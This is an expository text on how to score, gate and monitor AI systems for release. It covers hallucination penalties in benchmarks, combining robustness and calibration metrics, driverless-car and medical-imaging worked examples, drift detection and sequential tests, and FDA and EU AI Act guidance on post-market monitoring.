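Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while declining scores 0, so a model gets a higher average score by always guessing. Jackson and colleagues report that Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the persistent hallucination in language models to such scoring, because it reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training.

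The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the earlier formula for the operating threshold applies, with k as the cost of a false alarm and 1 as the cost of a miss. With a probability p of being right, answering pays only when

p > k/(1 + k).

The net score of AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With k = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

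The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that scoring causes models to guess. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all compete on benchmarks that reward accuracy, yet hallucination rates for their models range from 4% to 59%. Developers can evidently train models to decline more often before the benchmarks change. Also, some wrong answers aren't guesses. If a model is 95% confident in a false claim, answering still has a higher expected score than declining under a penalty of k = 1, and only better knowledge or calibration will help.

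Another objection is that penalties can reward unhelpful models. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 in the 2025 test and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues reply that this is rare, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. The leading models now score far above zero, so a model that declined every question would no longer rank near the top.

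A more serious difficulty is that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in seconds loses little if it is wrong, so a best guess is more useful than no answer. In medicine, the same behaviour could be dangerous. An instruction to answer only if confident doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, and a model that declines whenever it is less than 90% sure will score lower than one that declines only when it is less than 50% sure.

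Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can also create odd incentives. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its index and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 declined questions would score lower after correctly answering one of the questions it had declined. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but the hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12 of 21) to 60% (12 of 20), which would subtract 0.14.

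A test for a particular use can avoid these problems by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions and reporting wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the use isn't yet known, the tester can ask the model for its confidence in each answer and calculate the score at several penalties. A hospital and a software company can then choose different confidence thresholds from the same results.

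## Combining the measurements into a release decision

Testing one system may produce dozens of figures, including a miss rate for each kind of weather, a calibration error, results with a failed sensor and accuracy under attack. Someone has to use them to decide whether to release the system, release it with restrictions or reject it.

### A score, a profile or a set of gates

A weighted score multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. It always produces a ranking, but the weights determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. If accuracy and calibration have equal weights on the same scale, a system can make up for ten points lost on calibration by gaining ten on accuracy. That is reasonable when the weights express harm in a common unit, as when the invented hospital counted each miss as 99 false alarms. It is much harder to defend when nobody can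 explain what a point represents.

A profile lists the results separately and leaves readers to weigh them. It shows that one system is better overall only if that system is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one. This seldom happens when there are many measures. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of nine unrelated measures, the chance that one of them leads on all nine is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256.

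A gate is a minimum that a system must meet however well it does on other measurements. Gates prevent strong results on one measurement from offsetting unacceptable results on another, but they treat a system that barely misses the minimum the same as one that misses it by a wide margin, and they don't rank the systems that pass.

Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, uses both gates and weights. Under its *Protocol Overall Assessment* (2026), a car needs a minimum score in each stage to qualify for a given number of stars, so a high score in one stage can't make up for a low score in another. For commercial vehicles, the *CV Protocol Overall Assessment* adds a weighted average but uses it only for the annual "Best in Class" ranking. It is sensible to use gates to decide which systems are acceptable and a score to rank those that pass.

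### Three evaluations of many qualities

*PLEX*, the 2022 paper that borrowed the term "reliability" from engineering, used ten types of task in three areas:

- **Uncertainty:** calibration, selective prediction, recognising inputs from unknown classes, and matching the disagreement among human labellers.
- **Generalisation:** familiar data, changed inputs, and subgroups that were rare in training.
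- **Adaptation:** learning from a few examples, staying calibrated after doing so, and choosing which examples people should label next.

Tran and colleagues normalised the results and averaged them into one reliability score, using 139 metrics for image models and 54 for language models. A plain average like this gives more weight to areas with more metrics. The score rose with model size, but not every component did. On CIFAR-10, the largest image model was worse than the two smaller ones at giving its errors low confidence, with an AUROC of 89.2% compared with 93.6%. The datasets with the lowest scores also tended to be those least like ordinary photographs, such as satellite pictures and slides of bowel tissue, and a pathologist would learn more from the result on the slides than from the overall score.

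The study of 326 image models measured nine qualities: accuracy, three kinds of robustness (to attack, corruption and pictures from other domains), calibration, balance between classes, reliance on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape instead of texture, and model size. It left out the detection of unfamiliar inputs because that depends on the added detector as well as the model. Hesse and colleagues combined the nine qualities into a score called QUBA:

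QUBA = Σ wᵢ × (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the model's result on quality i, wᵢ is the weight, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation across the models, excluding the top and bottom tenth. Higher calibration error and larger size lower the score. The three kinds of robustness share one unit of weight, and so do the two measures of what the model relies on. Accuracy and size therefore each carry a sixth of the total weight.

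Hiera-B-Plus ranked second with a score of 1.03, and ConvNeXtV2-B ranked third with 0.96. But Hiera-B-Plus had more than five times the calibration error (0.0130 compared with 0.0023) and was less accurate (85% compared with 87%). Its main advantage was more even performance across classes. A hospital that acts on a model's stated probabilities would probably prefer ConvNeXtV2-B.

The ranking also depended heavily on the choice of attack. When Hesse and colleagues replaced their usual attacks with a stronger set called AutoAttack, the robustness of nearly all models collapsed, and the standard deviation of the robustness results fell from 0.11 to 0.03. The few models with adversarial training were then more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. Resistance to attack has only 1/18 of the weight, but a result 23 standard deviations above the mean still adds about 1.3 to the score, more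 than the previous winner's total of 1.08. Models with adversarial training took the top five places, with accuracies of 73% to 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the previous top five.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark and that users should choose their own weights. The top five models stayed fairly stable when the researchers doubled the weight of most qualities. But the AutoAttack case shows a weakness of any score measured in standard deviations, because the value of a given improvement depends on how much the other models vary.

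The third evaluation is a robotics competition held in 2025. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, describe its five tracks, which drew 143 teams. In one track, simulated robots had to cross rooms with people walking about. The ranking used

0.4 × success rate + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.3 × share of time at least half a metre from everyone.

The winner scored 70.2 and collided with a person in 32.4% of its runs. The organisers measured collisions but left them out of the scoring formula. The team with the fewest collisions in the final phase, 30.8%, came seventh. Ranking by collisions alone would also have been a mistake, because a robot can keep its collision rate low by hardly moving. In the first phase, the team with the lowest collision rate reached its goal in only 19% of runs. Setting a maximum collision rate and ranking only the teams that met it by score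 would have avoided both problems, though at these rates probably no team would have qualified.

Another track ranked lidar detectors by average precision after the sensors' mounting positions were changed. The winner scored 0.784 and the runner-up 0.765, but the winner's speed estimates were off by an average of 2.6 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for the runner-up. The runner-up would have won under the nuScenes detection score, which includes speed errors but treats all those above 1 metre per second alike.

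In the track on driving questions, the overall winner answered 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly in the final phase, while the organisers' baseline model answered 79% correctly. None of the five rankings included calibration or a miss rate at a fixed threshold. Omitting these measures may be acceptable in a competition meant to encourage new methods, but a high ranking is weak evidence that a robot is fit to work near people.

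### Can one quality stand in for another?

If two qualities always rose together, a tester could measure one and skip the other. Across the 326 models, accuracy and resistance to attack were positively correlated. But when Hesse and colleagues compared 11 ordinary models with adversarially trained counterparts, accuracy fell as resistance rose:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
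| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Share of accuracy kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Share of accuracy kept under corruption | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The two findings are compatible. Larger models tend to be both more accurate and more resistant, so the two qualities can be positively correlated across the market even if training specifically for resistance reduces accuracy. A correlation across finished models therefore doesn't predict what happens when a developer tries to improve one of them.

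The evidence on calibration is less clear. The increase in the table is only weakly significant, and the drop under corruption isn't significant. Earlier research found that adversarial training improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues reproduced that result on three older networks, where the ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09, but not on their broader set. Their paper is also inconsistent about accuracy, reporting a significant negative correlation with calibration error in one passage but omitting accuracy from the significant correlations in another.

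Among convolutional networks, models that resisted attacks better tended to handle corrupted inputs worse, but among transformers they tended to handle them better.

In *PLEX*, a model's fit to its original training data predicted most other results. The correlation between training loss and the overall reliability score was −0.98, so models with lower loss tended to be more reliable, but it was only −0.76 for the uncertainty tasks. The two exceptions to the pattern were calibration error and the AUROC for detecting the model's own errors, so both need their own tests.

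Developers can also face a trade-off within a single kind of damage. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) found that training on mildly damaged images gave better calibration, while training on severely damaged ones gave more robustness to extreme distortion. A developer who knows only the weighted score could favor calibration or robustness without meaning to.

### Where the misses occur

Suppose that 3% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, where it misses 5% of them, and that it misses 0.1% of the rest (invented figures). In 100,000 encounters:

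- 3,000 are in fog, and the car misses 150 pedestrians.
- 97,000 are in other conditions, and it misses 97.

The overall miss rate is 247 in 100,000, or about 0.25%, and about 61% of the misses occur in fog. This car would meet a requirement of 0.3% overall even though it misses one pedestrian in 20 in fog. If the maker halves the miss rate in clear air, the average drops to about 0.20%, but the miss rate in fog stays the same. If the same car moves to a valley where 20% of encounters are in fog, its overall miss rate rises to 1.08%.

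An average score can also hide failures in individual classes. *GF-Score* (2026) computed how much alteration an image model is certified to withstand, separately for each class. Two ImageNet models had positive average scores, but each had at least one class with no certified robustness.

Drug trials have long faced this problem because they often combine several outcomes into one. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the American drug regulator, cites a kidney trial that counted the first of three events in each patient. Of these first events, 52% were a doubling of a blood marker, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A drug could improve such a total by acting mainly on the marker, even while increasing deaths. The FDA therefore wants to see every component, and considers a combined outcome a fair summary only if its components are of similar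 importance. A missed pedestrian is clearly more serious than a needless stop, so a score combining the two would not meet this condition.

### Weather and faults together

Testing each condition and each fault separately isn't enough. Take a car with a camera and a radar, and these invented miss rates:

| | Both sensors working | Radar failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fog | 0.5% | 20% |

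Fog alone adds 0.4 percentage points and the radar fault alone adds 0.1, so a tester who adds the two effects would predict 0.6% for both together. The true figure is 20%, because each sensor had compensated when the other was impaired. When the radar fails in clear air, the camera still finds nearly everyone, but in fog the car depends on the radar.

If the radar fails 0.1% of the time regardless of the weather, fog and radar failure coincide in only 3 of 100,000 encounters. If freezing fog instead coats the radar with ice in a tenth of foggy encounters, they coincide in 300 of 100,000 and cause 60 of about 170 misses. Testers need to ask which faults a condition might cause, as well as how common each one is.

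They should also measure confidence in the combined cells. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a benchmark for models that take in several kinds of input, damages the inputs at the same time and records what share of the wrong answers came with high confidence. If that share rises, more of the system's errors come without a warning that a person or fallback could use.

Results from clean data can't replace a missing measurement under changed conditions. In the satellite tests, Lehmann and colleagues found a corruption that changed even the models' accuracy ranking.

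### When the grid is too large

Five kinds of weather, three light levels, four road types, three speed ranges and eight sensor states make 1,440 cells. At 3,000 encounters per cell, a full test would need 4.3 million encounters. A smaller test can still cover the cells that matter:

1. Remove cells that can't occur, such as heavy snow at a site that never gets any, and cells in which the system will reliably refuse to run. The refusal then needs a test of its own.
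2. Run a short screening test in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Five kinds of weather and eight sensor states already make 40 pairs, so this takes at least 40 cells, and usually not many more. It can expose a failure like the one in fog without radar, but it can miss a failure that also requires darkness, and it is too short to establish a rate.
3. Estimate the harm in each cell as its frequency times a pessimistic miss rate times the severity of a miss. Give the full number of encounters to the cells with the highest totals.
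4. Add rare cells in which a miss would probably kill someone, and cells where the weather could cause the fault.
5. Draw some of the remaining cells at random. If 59 random cells all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cells in that pool would pass.
6. Exclude from the operating conditions any cell for which there is neither a test nor a good argument.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach that Waymo uses to assess its fully driverless cars in situations likely to cause serious injury. Waymo checks how well its tests cover the foreseeable situations and how well the car performs in them. It also tracks how often new situations turn up, because frequent discoveries suggest that its list of situations is far from complete.

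Testers should deliberately collect encounters in rare conditions. A random sample of 3,000 encounters would contain only about 90 in fog, and 90 encounters without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate in fog is below about 3.3%. If testers collect 3,000 encounters in fog instead, they can still compute the overall miss rate by weighting each condition's miss rate by how often that condition occurs in use.

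### What happens when every gate must be passed

Suppose each gate is a statistical test at the 5% level, so a system that doesn't meet the gate's requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing. If a system must pass every gate to be released, an inadequate system still has at most a 5% chance of release, however many gates there are. That chance could grow with each added gate if passing any one were enough. The FDA calculates that with ten independent outcomes, each tested at 2.5%, a useless drug has about a 22% chance of appearing to work on at least one. A developer who runs ten benchmarks and advertises the best result benefits from the same effect.

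Requiring the system to pass every gate removes this problem. A system that misses too many pedestrians in fog can't be released without passing the fog gate, which it has at most a 5% chance of doing. The other gates can only lower its chance of release. The probability of releasing an inadequate system therefore stays at or below 5%, however many gates there are and whether or not their results are related.

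Requiring a system to pass every gate can reject adequate systems. An adequate system with a 90% chance at each of four independent gates passes all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and with ten gates this falls to 35%. If the results are positively related, because a lucky set of test drives helps at several gates, the chance of passing all four lies between 66% and 90%.

Loosening each gate would make it too easy to release a system that fails only one requirement. Suppose each of four independent gates has a 5% chance of passing a system that fails its requirement. A system that fails all four requirements would then be released only about 6 times in a million, which looks needlessly strict. Loosening each gate to 47% would raise that chance to 5%, but it would also give a system that is excellent in every way except in fog a 47% chance of release. The FDA rejects even a small loosening,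 from 5% to 6% or 7%, when a drug must succeed on every outcome.

A better remedy is to test more. A system whose true miss rate is a tenth of the limit has, as in the earlier example, a 74% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss. If it has to do so under each of four conditions, its chance of release falls to 30%. With 6,300 encounters per condition and up to two misses allowed in each, that chance rises to 90%, and a bad system is no more likely to pass than before.

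Another remedy is to have fewer gates. The FDA advises drug makers to think carefully before requiring success on more than two outcomes. A car probably needs more than two, but a measure that wouldn't change the decision belongs in the profile. Deciding in advance which measures are gates also avoids an argument about whether a failed gate mattered.

The 5% guarantee covers one attempt. If a maker submits the same inadequate system ten times, with fresh test data each time, its chance of passing at least once can reach 40%. The maker should therefore resubmit a failed system only after a documented change, or under a retest plan that the parties agreed on before the first result.

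### Judgement and restricted release

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposed applying fixed rules first and then judgement. The evaluation ends if a car breaks one of the rules in testing. Otherwise, assessors weigh the likelihood and severity of the remaining failures.

Waymo relies more on judgement. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, including collision avoidance, predicted crash rates, cybersecurity and compliance with traffic rules. The company sets targets for them before each evaluation, a steering committee recommends a decision, and a safety board makes it. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, and a single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked releases. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number.

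The paper's objection to combining the measurements into a single number is right, but it doesn't rule out gates, which check each measurement against its own limit. The paper omits its targets, so an outsider can't tell how far below a target a car may fall and still be approved. A committee is useful for considering unexpected findings and choosing among acceptable systems, but it shouldn't have to decide under deadline pressure whether a 5% miss rate in fog is tolerable.

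The best objection to gates is that refusing to release an imperfect system can do harm if the alternative is worse. Suppose human drivers miss 2% of pedestrians in fog and 0.45% in clear air, while the car described above misses 5% in fog and 0.1% in clear air (again invented). Human drivers then miss about 0.50% overall and the car only 0.25%, so refusing to release the car would double the number of misses. But if the car drives only in clear air and people drive in fog, the overall rate falls to 0.16%.

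When Waymo approves a release, it can exclude weather that the car handles poorly, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and give more of that mileage to cities the company understands better. A mileage cap limits the number of people harmed if the estimated failure rate turns out to be too low, though it doesn't make any trip safer.

### A scorecard for two detectors

An operator of driverless shuttles is choosing between two pedestrian detectors, C and D. All the results are invented, and lower is better throughout:

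| | Limit | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in clear air | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Pedestrians missed in fog | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Pedestrians missed in fog with one camera lost | 3% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Reports that are false | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Errors under attack | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The tests used 20,000 encounters in clear air, 2,000 in fog, and 1,000 in fog with a lost camera. At 95% confidence, D's three miss rates are below about 0.4%, 1.2% and 2.4%, so it passes those gates with allowance for chance. Assume that it passes the other three in the same way. The methods then disagree:

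| Method | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six figures | 8.0% | 10.5% | C leads |
| The same average without attacks | 3.6% | 2.5% | D leads |
| Overall miss rate with 3% of encounters in fog | 0.25% | 0.32% | C leads |
| Profile | Better on four | Better on two | Undecided |
| Gates | Fails two | Passes all | D passes |

The first average is nearly useless. C leads entirely because of its 20-point advantage under attack, which outweighs its much higher miss rates in fog only because the errors under attack are large numbers.

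The overall miss rate should be taken more seriously, because it counts one kind of harm in one unit. In a year when 3% of encounters happen in fog, C would miss fewer pedestrians than D. But D would miss fewer if fog accounted for more than about 4.5% of encounters, which could easily happen in a bad winter.

The operator should release D for the conditions in the test. It should restrict C to clear air, where C misses a third as many pedestrians as D. The restriction works only if the shuttle recognises fog and stops. To cut C's misses to 1.5% of all foggy encounters, a monitor would have to stop the shuttle in time in at least 70% of them. The operator also needs to test this with a camera missing, since the monitor may depend on the same camera.

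If no monitor can do this, or if the shuttle can't safely stop on its route, the operator should refuse C. At 3% fog, using D instead would result in about 68 more misses per 100,000 encounters. An operator who finds that increase unacceptable can argue for different limits before the next test, but shouldn't waive the fog gate after seeing which detector failed it.

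## Checking that the evidence still holds in use

The shuttle operator who releases detector D has test results for one software version, one set of cameras and the weather during one test period. If the supplier later updates the software or a garage fits a different camera, those results no longer describe the system in use.

### Why evidence expires

A new version of a model can make errors that the old one didn't. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues apply the same caution to any change in a prompt, policy, tool or workflow, and want developers to document each change and retest whatever it affects. Evidence can also become invalid while the model stays the same. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, and a test run before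 the procedure changed would have marked the same answer as correct.

Newer equipment isn't always better for the task. When Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine, they used a new phone whose magnetic sensor has noise of up to 0.45 microtesla on one axis. The distortions that identify a location range only from about −0.7 to 1.2 microtesla. The team can't rule out that the phone caused part of the drop in precision.

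Users' behavior changes too. Staff who come to trust an alarm may stop checking the scans it does not flag, which can harm patients even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

### Monitoring in five steps

1. **Record exposure.** The hospital needs the number of scans to turn error counts into rates. The log should also include the software version, the scanner, the threshold and whether anyone acted on the output.

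2. **Watch inputs and scores.** This needs no labels, so a hospital can do it every day. Useful figures include image brightness, the share of scans that raise an alert, average confidence and how often staff override the system. Pan and colleagues also list errors on "sentinel" cases, which are fixed cases with known answers that the operator runs again and again. If those answers change, something in the software has changed, even if the supplier announced no update.

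3. **Label a random sample.** The sample has to come from everything the system processed, including scans without an alert. The people who label it shouldn't see the system's output first.

4. **Compare the results with the release figures**, using the same definition of failure and the same threshold, separately for each operating condition. If fog rises from 3% to 20% of encounters, detector D's overall miss rate goes from 0.32% to 0.40% although D is no worse in either kind of weather.

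5. **Act by a rule fixed beforehand.** The rule should state which result triggers which action, who decides and how quickly. Without one, a manager who doesn't want to switch the system off can always ask for another month of data.

### Drift alarms and lost performance

A drift alarm goes off when inputs or scores differ from those in the release test. It can go off when performance has not dropped, and it can miss a drop that has occurred.

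With enough data, an alarm will respond to differences that don't matter. Suppose average confidence moves from 0.900 to 0.902, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 (invented figures). Over 100,000 scans the standard error is about 0.0003, so the shift is more than six standard errors and almost any test will flag it, even if the system is making no more errors than before.

The opposite case, in which answers become wrong without setting off any drift alarm, is more dangerous. Pure concept shift is one example. Averages can also hide a local fault. Suppose 2% of a hospital's scans come from a portable scanner that is wearing out, and the error rate on those scans rises from 2% to 30%. The overall error rate rises by only 0.56 percentage points, and the other 98% of inputs look unchanged. The hospital would be more likely to notice the fault if it checked each scanner separately.

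Drift alarms are still useful because they are fast and take little effort to run. When one goes off for a particular scanner, the hospital can label 100 extra scans from that scanner the same week. It should keep these scans separate from the random sample, or weight them, because otherwise that scanner will count for too much in the overall error rate.

### Late, selective and altered labels

Some errors take years to come to light. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that measured cancers that screening had missed. The trial counted a cancer as an "interval cancer" if doctors diagnosed it between two screening rounds, or within two years after the last scheduled one. If a screening programme plots its known misses by month of screening, recent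 months will therefore look better than they were, because some of their misses haven't surfaced yet. It's fairer to compare months after the same waiting time, for example by counting only the cancers that appear within six months of each screening.

Labels can also be missing for the cases that matter most. Suppose the X-ray hospital checks only the scans that raise an alert. At release, the system raised 59 alerts per 1,000 scans, 40 of them correct. A year later it raises 44, of which 30 are correct (invented figures). Precision is still 68%, and staff may welcome having fewer alerts. But if 50 scans in 1,000 still show a collapsed lung, the system now misses 20 of them instead of 10.

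Checking a system in use is hardest when its output changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a sepsis alarm gives 100 patients a risk of 40%, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff treat all 100, which prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the system appears to overestimate the risk by 20 percentage points, although its estimate was right for untreated patients. If the developer then lowers the estimate to 20% and the hospital treats only patients above 30%, the next 100 such patients will go untreated and 40 will develop sepsis.

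Recording who received treatment helps, but comparing only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors tend to leave the healthier ones untreated. Withholding some alerts at random gives a cleaner comparison, but it is defensible only where doctors don't know whether the alert helps, and it needs ethical approval.

### The cost of noticing a small rise

Suppose the release test found an error rate of 2%, and the hospital wants to know if it has risen to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the test's "power"). For a rise from p₀ to p₁, the number of labelled cases is roughly

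n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With 50 labels a day, this gives:

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Labelled cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 390 | 8 days |
| 3% | about 1,400 | 4 weeks |
| 2.5% | about 5,200 | 15 weeks |

In 1,400 cases, the hospital should expect 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Setting the alarm at 37 errors comes close to meeting both targets. If the hospital takes 200 scans a day, the system will make about 56 extra errors over those four weeks.

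Two assumptions make these numbers optimistic. First, the formula treats the 2% as exact, but that rate was also estimated from a test. If both rates come from samples of equal size, each sample needs about 3,000 cases. Second, the formula covers errors of every kind, but a rise in the miss rate appears only in scans that show the condition. Detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 30% takes about 109 scans that show a collapsed lung. Finding that many means labelling about 2,200 random scans, which takes more than six weeks.

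### Looking once or looking every day

The 1,400 cases are for a fixed test, in which the hospital checks the result only once, at the end. If staff check every week and raise the alarm as soon as the result crosses the 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false alarm over the four weeks rises to roughly 12%. The hospital can validly repeat the fixed test every four weeks, but with 13 tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49% (1 − 0.95¹³).

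A sequential test lets the hospital check the results after every case because its limits allow for repeated checks. In the classic version, each error adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, to a running score, and each correct output subtracts ln(0.98/0.97), or 0.0103. The hospital raises the alarm when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and concludes that the error rate is still 2% when the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. On average this takes about 860 cases if the true rate is 3% and about 690 if it is 2%, although by chance it can take more than 1,400.

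That test ends once it reaches a decision, but a hospital has to keep monitoring. To do so, the hospital can reset the score to zero whenever it turns negative and set a higher limit for the alarm. With a limit of 4.5 and 50 labels a day, a false alarm occurs about once every two to three years, and a rise in the error rate to 3% takes about a month to detect. The repeated fixed test is only slightly worse, with a false alarm about every year and a half and a delay of about five weeks. The main advantage of the sequential method is that it detects large increases quickly. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the score reaches the limit after about 150 cases, or three days, while a fixed test gives no result until its closing date.

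These calculations assume that cases are independent. Pan and colleagues warn that live data often violate such assumptions, and a run of errors from one faulty scanner can set off an alarm that would be rare if the cases were independent.

### Recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw

The right response depends on what the labelled cases reveal:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The system ranks cases as well as before, but its probabilities are off | Recalibrate on recent cases |
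| The ranking itself is worse, and there are enough recent labels | Retrain, then repeat the release tests |
| The loss is confined to one scanner, site or kind of weather | Restrict the system to the other conditions |
| Serious failures exceed the limit, or nobody can find the cause | Withdraw the system |

Restricting the system usually has to come before retraining it, because retraining takes time and the failures continue meanwhile. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging, to pausing or requiring human confirmation, to isolating the system.

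An update can improve one measure and worsen another. The invented X-ray classifier made 29 errors in 1,000 scans: 10 misses and 19 false alarms. Suppose a retrained version makes 14 misses and 7 false alarms. Accuracy rises from 97.1% to 97.9% and precision from 68% to 84%, but if a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 1,009 false alarms to 1,393. A developer who tracked only accuracy would release the new version. Developers therefore have to test every gate again after an update, preferably by running the new version beside the old one on the same cases before anyone acts on its output.

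Withdrawing an AI system is safe only if people can still do the job without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies. Before they began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. A single before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, but it's a good reason for staff to keep practising without the system.

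### American guidance on changes and monitoring

The maker of a medical device normally needs FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker can describe future changes in its original application, in a "predetermined change control plan". Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's final, non-binding guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

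In the December 2024 edition of that guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each with its own tests and pass criteria. The plan should name any triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift. If a new version doesn't meet the criteria and the plan is at fault, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. A maker that departs from its plan risks having its products seized.

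The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original can reveal a gradual decline. If each update may raise the miss rate by half a percentage point, ten updates can raise it by five points and still pass every comparison with the previous version.

Such plans cover changes the maker intends, but a hospital's patients and scanners also change in ways no one planned. The FDA addressed this in January 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that makers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finishing it among the agency's top priorities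 for the following twelve months.

The FDA has not yet settled how makers should monitor AI devices in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency noted that makers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer look and how makers define and respond to degraded performance. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) seeks views on monitoring generative AI devices.

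RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the industry's view that existing quality systems already cover feedback, complaints and surveillance after sale. Using those systems avoids duplicate paperwork, and they are a sensible place to run a monitoring programme. But complaints can't replace a labelled sample. A radiologist who never learns of a missed collapse won't complain about it, and a rise in errors from 2% to 3% is too small for anyone to notice case by case.

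### European duties after sale

In the European Union, medical device law already requires makers to collect data on how their products perform in use and to report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the AI Act also requires a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, including hospitals, to monitor it according to its instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

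The Act has a counterpart to the American change plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the maker specified in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. None of these articles specifies how many cases to label or how quickly a maker must detect a given rise in errors, so the hospital in the worked example would have to put its 1,400 cases and the miss rate into the contract.

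### A randomised test of radiologists and AI

Monitoring compares a system's current performance with its past performance. It can't establish whether patients are better off than they would be without the system, because nobody observes the same patients both with and without it. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect, and it tests the AI together with the people who use it.

A model's score when tested alone can differ greatly from the scores of people using it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access averaged 76% and those without averaged 74%, a difference that chance could explain, while the model alone scored 92%. A hospital that relied on the 92% would have badly overestimated the benefit of giving its doctors access.

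The Swedish mammography trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI sorted each examination for reading by one radiologist or two. Sánchez gives these results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
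| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial avoids several problems that affect monitoring. Both groups attended in the same period, so a change in equipment or patients would affect both. The trial counted missed cancers in both groups whether or not the AI had flagged anything, and its results include the effect of how radiologists used the AI's output.

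The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and it did. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this one had.

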